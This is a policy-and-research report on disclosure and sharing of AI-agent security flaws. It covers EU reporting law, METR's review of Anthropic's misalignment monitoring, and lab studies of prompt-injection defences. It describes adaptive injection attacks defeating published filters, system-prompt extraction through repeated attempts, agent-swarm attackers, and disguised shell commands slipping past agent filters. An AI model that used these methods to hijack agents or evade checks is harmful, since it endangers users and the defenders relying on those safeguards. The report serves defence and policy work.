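The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they learn is being actively exploited. The reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026.

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
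2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with general information about the flaw and any measures taken.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation, it sends a final report on the flaw, its severity and the repair.

The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. But neither the manufacturer nor the authorities have to send the report to another vendor whose agent may have the same weakness.

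In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes reporting of this kind from information sharing. Companies report incidents to an authority so that it can oversee them, while members of a sharing group both give and receive information. An authority could pass on what it learns, and the Act lets authorities warn the public in some circumstances, but they have good reason to be careful. Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched flaws would be a target for hackers and a temptation for intelligence agencies.

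Many agent flaws will never trigger a report. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review exposed a serious flaw, but a researcher's demonstration is not active exploitation, so the 24-hour rule would not have applied. The Act covers products with digital elements and the remote processing they need to function. It should therefore cover the bookkeeper's desktop app, but may not cover an agent that exists only as a website.

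A separate duty in the same law could do more for other defenders. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers that release a security update must publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, including a description of each flaw and its severity. In justified cases they may wait until users have had the chance to install the update. If regulators apply the rule to harness flaws, silent fixes will become illegal for many agents sold in Europe. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a retrained model, because retraining may make an attack rarer without preventing it entirely.

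The Forum also warns that reporting rules can discourage sharing. A company may tell its peers less if describing a problem to them creates a duty to notify a regulator. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the duty depend on what happened to the product, as the 24-hour rule does, rather than on whether the company discussed it with anyone.

### Outside reviewers who see confidential material

An AI company can also show its unpublished evidence to an independent reviewer, who then publishes an assessment of it. METR, the AI safety organisation that helped examine the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in this way. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes.

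METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. That is a strong argument for confidential review, and a reason to be wary of what other companies publish about their own safeguards. But this is only one case, and it concerned monitoring for misbehaving models, which only partly overlaps with security against outside attackers.

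The review helped other developers less, because they learned that Anthropic's monitoring had weaknesses but not what those were, and so could not check their own systems for them. The same thing happened after CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI quickly fixed two flaws, but other companies still could not identify them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside assessors longer-term access and described the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

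| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

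Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Both companies can probably redact most of what another agent builder would want to know, such as how a filter works or which route an attacker used. An assessor could still report that a fix was incomplete, as Meged did after each of Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code. That would help customers even without the details.

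Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. When examiners see the same mistake at several banks, their regulator can send guidance to the whole industry without naming those banks. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to notice weaknesses they share. Its confidentiality agreements determine whether it may tell one company, even in general terms, what it learned at the other. If both companies allowed this, METR could pass lessons between them without giving attackers a description of either product.

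### Sending one report to every affected developer

Reviewers and closed groups mostly pass on what a company already knows. An outsider who finds a flaw that affects several companies may be the only person who knows how far it extends. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The CERT Coordination Center does similar work for conventional software.

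FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues later built, puts part of this proposal into practice. They consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People filing reports wanted a short form, while the companies receiving them wanted enough detail to act on.

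FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by asking a few questions first and then showing only the fields that apply. Only six fields are compulsory. It produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which the reporter can download and send privately, or choose several developers and coordinators to receive at once. It also accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems did.

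With a system like this, Guan could have written one report on Comment and Control, and Anthropic, Google and GitHub would have learned on the same day that their agents shared a weakness. They could have compared fixes during a joint embargo. GitHub's engineers already knew something about how secrets could leak between processes, so the comparison might have exposed the problem with blocking a single command.

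The consultation shows that the form is usable, but not that it speeds up repairs. Several practical problems could limit its effect:

- Vendors whose staff find a flaw themselves, as OpenAI's did with Atlas, have no obligation to file a report.
- A reporter may not know which products are affected, and the small companies most in need of a warning may not be on the list of recipients.
- Every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, especially if the report contains a working attack.
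- Vendors that receive the same report can still keep their fixes from each other.

A coordination centre could handle the second and third problems better than a form can. It could send a general description to a wide group and release the rest, including the attack text, only to companies that confirm they have the flaw. It could also set a common publication date, so that the first vendor to finish its fix would not expose the others. Like Gold Eagle and the planned AI-ISAC, the centre would need money, staff and enough trust that vendors take its messages seriously.

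Shared reports would also produce data that nobody has now. A coordinator could record each time two people reported the same flaw and how long each vendor took to respond. With even rough data, researchers could replace the invented attack rates and repair times in the worked example with measurements from real agents.

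## Experiments on secret, shared and reused defences

Nobody has collected such measurements from real agents, but researchers have attacked many AI defences in the laboratory. Their experiments give some idea of what a vendor gains by keeping a defence secret, what it misses by testing alone, and how far flaws and fixes in one product apply to others.

### Twelve published defences against stronger attackers

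Designers of AI defences often report that their defences stop almost all attacks. They usually test with a fixed list of known attacks, or with general attack programs that aren't adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one.

One search program kept a pool of promising injections, asked a language model to improve them, and tried the new versions on the defended agent, up to 800 times per scenario. Another program used reinforcement learning to learn to write attacks. More than 500 people also entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The table compares fixed attacks with the search program for seven of the defences. The filters were tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON with Llama 3.3 70B.

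| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on simulated injections | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | Filters incoming text | 26% | 94% |
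| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 23% | 95% |

The other five defences did no better. Attackers beat RPO and Circuit Breakers, which target jailbreaks, at least 96% of the time. They beat Protect AI's detector about 90% of the time, and StruQ and Data Sentinel every time.

Results also depended on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting may have helped with this model. Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget would do better.

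The attackers knew different amounts about the defences. The reinforcement-learning program received the methods section of each defence's paper. The search program saw each filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious, which a vendor could hide. The human contestants didn't know whether a defence was present at all. Even so, at least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which is more feedback than most real attackers get.

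### What hiding a defence adds

MELON most directly measures how much secrecy helps a defence. It runs the agent normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a dummy request to summarise the material. If the bookkeeper's agent tries to upload the client list during the second run, the instruction must have come from the supplier's page. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an injection that does nothing while the agent is summarising.

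With no defence, the search program succeeded in every scenario against Llama 3.3 70B. With MELON in place, it still succeeded in 76% of scenarios when Nasr and colleagues gave it no information about the defence, and in 95% when they gave it full knowledge. About four-fifths of MELON's protection therefore depended on secrecy, since the share of attacks it stopped fell from 24% to 5%. The comparison covers one model and 80 scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot between runs.

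MELON depends on a secret method, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. Data Sentinel depends on a secret word, which is closer to a key. It asks a separate model to repeat the word while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Nasr and colleagues beat it with text that redefined the agent's task but still let the detector repeat the word. Their program's score depended partly on how readily the detector repeated the word, which an outsider would not normally see. Still, a secret word is of little use if an attack can succeed while the detector continues to repeat it.

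Later studies rarely isolate the effect of secrecy because they tend to change several things at once. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) compares a static attacker who doesn't know the defence with an adaptive one who does, and bases claims of robustness on the adaptive attacker. *AttriGuard* (2026) also compares a "realistic" attacker who knows nothing about the defence with an adaptive one who knows everything about it. This is a sensible way to test a defence's strength, but it can't show how much of the adaptive attacker's success comes from knowing the defence rather than from persistence.

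*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of defences. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against one combination and 0.4% against another. Both rates rose to 8.0% when the attacks took account of the exact defences and their order. An attacker who adapted without knowing the defences might have achieved some of that increase. In *AutoDojo*, for example, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of attacks that a program had optimised with a small budget.

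An attacker can defeat a hidden defence through persistence alone. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, placed three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions. A program posing as a user then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning only from the replies. Five defences that relied on a model each suffered a severe leak after 39 to 277 rounds, or roughly 390 to 2,770 attempts. A vendor might notice that many attempts from one account but might miss them if the attacker spread them over many accounts.

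The same study found no leaks in 15,000 attempts when ordinary code checked each reply, but it could have missed some. The code blocked replies that contained text from the instructions, and the researchers counted a leak only when such text appeared. A secret spelled backwards could have passed the check uncounted, and an attacker who learned how the check worked would probably try something like that. Deep and several colleagues work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and recommends its own tools in the paper.

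### What a better-informed attacker can do

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came closer to varying knowledge alone. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that try injections, compare scores and leave notes for one another. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the group tries to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's request. The actions are mostly harmless, so the test measures whether the target follows injected instructions, not whether it recognises danger.

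In one Google experiment, the attacker could see the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and at most 150 tries per scenario, this raised the share of scenarios the attacker broke by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the target. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the share rose from 0% to 8%. OpenAI hides its agent's full reasoning because it expects attackers to benefit from seeing it, and the Google results suggest that they do, but only modestly.

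Another experiment varied what the attacker knew about earlier successful attacks. The table shows the share of scenarios the attacker broke within 150 tries when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target.

| What the attacker had | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|
| No record of past attacks | 9% | 65% |
| Strategies collected from attacks on an older Gemini model | 27% | 66% |
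| An empty record that it updated after each success | 39% | 95% |

The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success but hardly helped the stronger one, which could presumably find similar strategies itself. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a "Goldilocks zone". But the stronger attacker gained a great deal from fresh notes on its current target, so recent information about a particular product may remain dangerous for longer than a general list of strategies.

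Both experiments varied what the attacker knew about the target's reasoning or past attacks, not what it knew about how a defence worked. None of these 2026 studies tested the same adaptive attacker both with and without a description of the defence. The 2025 MELON comparison is still the closest to such a test.

### Why a bigger collection of attacks can teach less

A vendor that keeps its attacks and fixes secret has to train its agent on the attacks it finds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding more attacks sometimes didn't help.

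1. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. Both programs learn to write injections by trial and error.
2. They kept every injection that worked. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and broke 33.39% of the tasks at least once. PISmith produced 7,132 and broke 68.75%.
3. They retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
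4. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. One attack used fixed injections, and the other two rewrote theirs up to about 250 times per task. For each copy, He and colleagues reported the highest of the three success rates.

Attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on the smaller one. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap this large would still occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers picked ones where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*).

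He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with another kind of retraining, in which the model imitates examples of correct behaviour. They also built their own attack program, described below. Each cell gives the worst attack success rate after retraining.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | The new program's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
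| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But outside the first row, the two programs differ by only one or two tasks, and on Llama their collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671). The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they only weakly support the claim that it usually makes the defence worse.

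Some of the low rates also came with a drop in ordinary task completion. Llama completed 40.21% of these tasks before retraining, but only about 16% after imitating examples built from either program's attacks. An agent that abandons most of its tasks gives an attacker fewer chances to hijack it.

More attacks can teach an agent less, probably because the attacks repeat the same trick. An attack program earns a reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a reliable trick, it gains little by looking for another. Suppose it learns to tell the bookkeeper's agent that the price comparison is already finished and a new task has begun. It can use that trick on hundreds of tasks, changing the names and wording each time. An agent trained on these injections sees many examples but learns to resist only one trick.

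Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these features mainly reward differences in the text. RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. PISmith reduces its incentive to explore once its attacks succeed often enough.

To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies, then had a model score how well that list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine rounds.

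The paper's own program gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't on the list, and it reached about 0.60. It also produced the largest collection on Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 attacks, and the most robust agents in every row of the table. So a large collection does no harm if its attacks are varied, though the collections also differed in other ways that may have affected the results.

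The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections succeeded against it in at most 10% of the 40 tasks, on three models. They learned from the agent's behaviour but had no instructions for beating PIPETTE in particular. An attacker who had read the paper might do better, as the informed attacker did against MELON.

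### Would pooling attacks help?

If two companies' attack programs each get stuck on a different trick, an agent trained on both collections of attacks should learn to resist both tricks. This is an inference, because He and colleagues never retrained a model on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections combined and had no attacks from separate companies. Pooling would add much less if the companies' programs all settled on the same few tricks, which is possible because they learn in similar ways. The PIPETTE results also suggest that a company can find more variety without sharing, by rewarding its own program for new strategies.

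The human competition gives some support to pooling. Three contestants attempted all 29 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The full group of contestants, who worked independently, succeeded in 100%. Some of the group's advantage came from making more attempts, so the result doesn't show that sharing is better than working harder.

A more immediate problem for small developers is that they can't run the best attack programs. Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers withhold theirs for fear of misuse, so nobody else can try them on a new model. The only public program the team could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's usual protections on. A version of the team's own attacker broke 6 within 25 tries. The numbers are small, but a firm with only the public program would have underestimated the danger.

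Public collections of attacks are easier to obtain. *SoK* (2026) merges openly licensed datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 into one collection. It removes exact duplicates and, where possible, separates the reusable part of each attack from the specific harm it aims to cause. This separation is probably more useful than removing exact duplicates, which leaves reworded versions of the same trick in place. Companies that pooled their private attacks would need to do something similar, or they could receive thousands of copies of attacks they already had.

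### How well attacks carry over between models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules. The organisers added successful attacks to a benchmark. They found that attacks often worked on other models and tasks, although less is known about how often they do so now.

The 2026 contest focused on instructions hidden in outside material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

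The organisers released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models. We can't use them to estimate how often attacks transfer, because the organisers seem to have chosen attacks that didn't. Releasing only such attacks could be a way to publish working examples at lower risk, though the remaining risk falls on Qwen users.

Kurakin and colleagues report that old attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But when they used Gemini 4 Argon to attack another copy of itself, with up to 320 tries, it succeeded in 34% of their scenarios.

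Publishing an old injection may therefore do little harm to customers of a company that has already trained against it. Customers of weaker models are more exposed. Within 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon broke 13% of the scenarios when it attacked itself, 95% when it attacked Kimi K3, and 99% when it attacked GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Google's developers evidently know how to make a model more resistant than these three, and the makers of open models could gain a lot from learning how. The comparison may favour Google a little, because Google designed the test.

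### The same weakness in many agents

Different agents can also have the same ordinary software mistakes even when their developers copy nothing from each other. In June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents let dangerous commands reach the user's computer. Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it benefits from an alarming headline, but it also describes its test cases, lists its failed attempts and explains what had to go wrong for each attack to work.

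Many agents run commands through a shell, a program that interprets typed instructions. Some first check each command against a list of dangerous patterns, but a decades-old trick can get around this check. The shell rewrites a command before running it, for example by removing quotation marks, so a command that matches none of the patterns can become dangerous afterwards.

The headline figure combines several different problems, as Adversa AI itself points out.

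| Agents | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode and Goose | A filter that reads the command's original text | Nearly all the disguised commands got through, including 16 of 16 on opencode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
| Cline and Roo Code | A filter that splits the command into parts first | Some got through: 2 of 13 on Cline and 4 of 18 on Roo Code |
| Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter | The user approves commands | No protection if the user turns on automatic approval |
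| OpenHands and SWE-agent | A sandbox | No protection if the user chooses to run the agent outside it |

Only five of the ten therefore had a filter that disguised commands could fool. The attacks also required the model to issue the command. Adversa AI's live tests used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused direct requests to do damage but often complied when the command looked like a routine part of the job.

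The eleventh agent, Continue, handled the problem much better. Its filter works out more of what the shell will do, and asks the user when it can't determine this. In its normal mode, Continue blocked or asked the user about all 24 commands in a live test. In a mode that approves commands automatically, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run.

Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could copy Continue's design in two days. It also wants developers to share a set of test commands, so that each project doesn't have to rediscover the problem. That would save work, but secrecy did not cause the duplication in this case, because Continue's code was already public, as was the code of the other ten. Their developers may not have known that Continue had solved the problem, or may have disliked its frequent requests for permission.

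### When a repair carries over

A fix that works in one product can also cause trouble in another. Chen and colleagues combined four defences, which together blocked every fixed attack but let the agent complete only 5% of ordinary tasks. They traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For instance, one defence might reword a request, and another would then block the agent's action because it no longer matched the user's words. Changing how the defences passed information to one another raised completion to 35%.

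The researchers then wrote 11 general rules based on their measurements and repairs, and gave them to OpenAI's coding agent Codex to repair six combinations they hadn't used to write the rules. Compared with repairs based on the source code alone, the rules raised completion of ordinary tasks from 85.4% to 100%, and completion under attack from 71.9% to 87.2%. No attack succeeded against the combinations repaired with the rules.

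This is encouraging evidence that lessons from one repair can help with another. The general rules also worked better than individual cases, which suggests that a vendor could help other developers without describing each of its flaws. But the same researchers wrote the rules and set the test, and the gain was in getting work done, not in blocking more attacks.

### The risk that shared defences fail together

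If every developer copies the same defence, an attacker who beats it once can beat it everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten agents have separate defences, each with a 20% chance of failing in a given year. On average two will fail, but the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If all ten instead adopt a better defence with a 5% chance of failing, the average number of failures falls to 0.5, but the chance of losing all ten at once rises to 5%. A customer who uses one agent should prefer the shared defence, while a government worried about a nationwide failure might not.

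Some of the experiments support this concern. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are all small language models trained on known attacks and harmless text. The same search program beat all three, and adding more filters did not solve the problem. Adversa AI tested eight open-source scanners that check add-ons for agents, and one malicious add-on got past all eight. Continue's filter still misses some disguised commands, so if the other ten projects copied it exactly, they would have the same gaps.

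However, the invented example assumes that separate defences fail independently, and real ones often don't. Hermes, opencode and Goose all checked the wrong version of a command. The Comment and Control attack worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Keeping defences secret does not make them different. Developers working alone can make the same mistake, and secrecy prevents anyone from warning the rest. Developers could reduce the risk of shared failure by exchanging test cases and general rules while building their own filters. They could also put a shared filter behind a separate limit on what the agent can do, so that an attacker would have to beat both.

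None of these studies compares what developers gain from seeing another developer's fix with what attackers gain from seeing it. Researchers could test this by giving matched teams the same flawed agent and showing half of them another company's account of its fix. They would record how long each team took, how often adaptive attackers still got through, and how much ordinary work the agent could do. Matched attackers, half of them given the same account, would attack unrepaired agents. AI agents could act as both developers and attackers, as Codex did for Chen and colleagues, making it affordable to repeat the experiment hundreds of times. The flaws should include both mistakes in the harness and the model's susceptibility to persuasion, since disclosure may well help defenders with one and attackers with the other.
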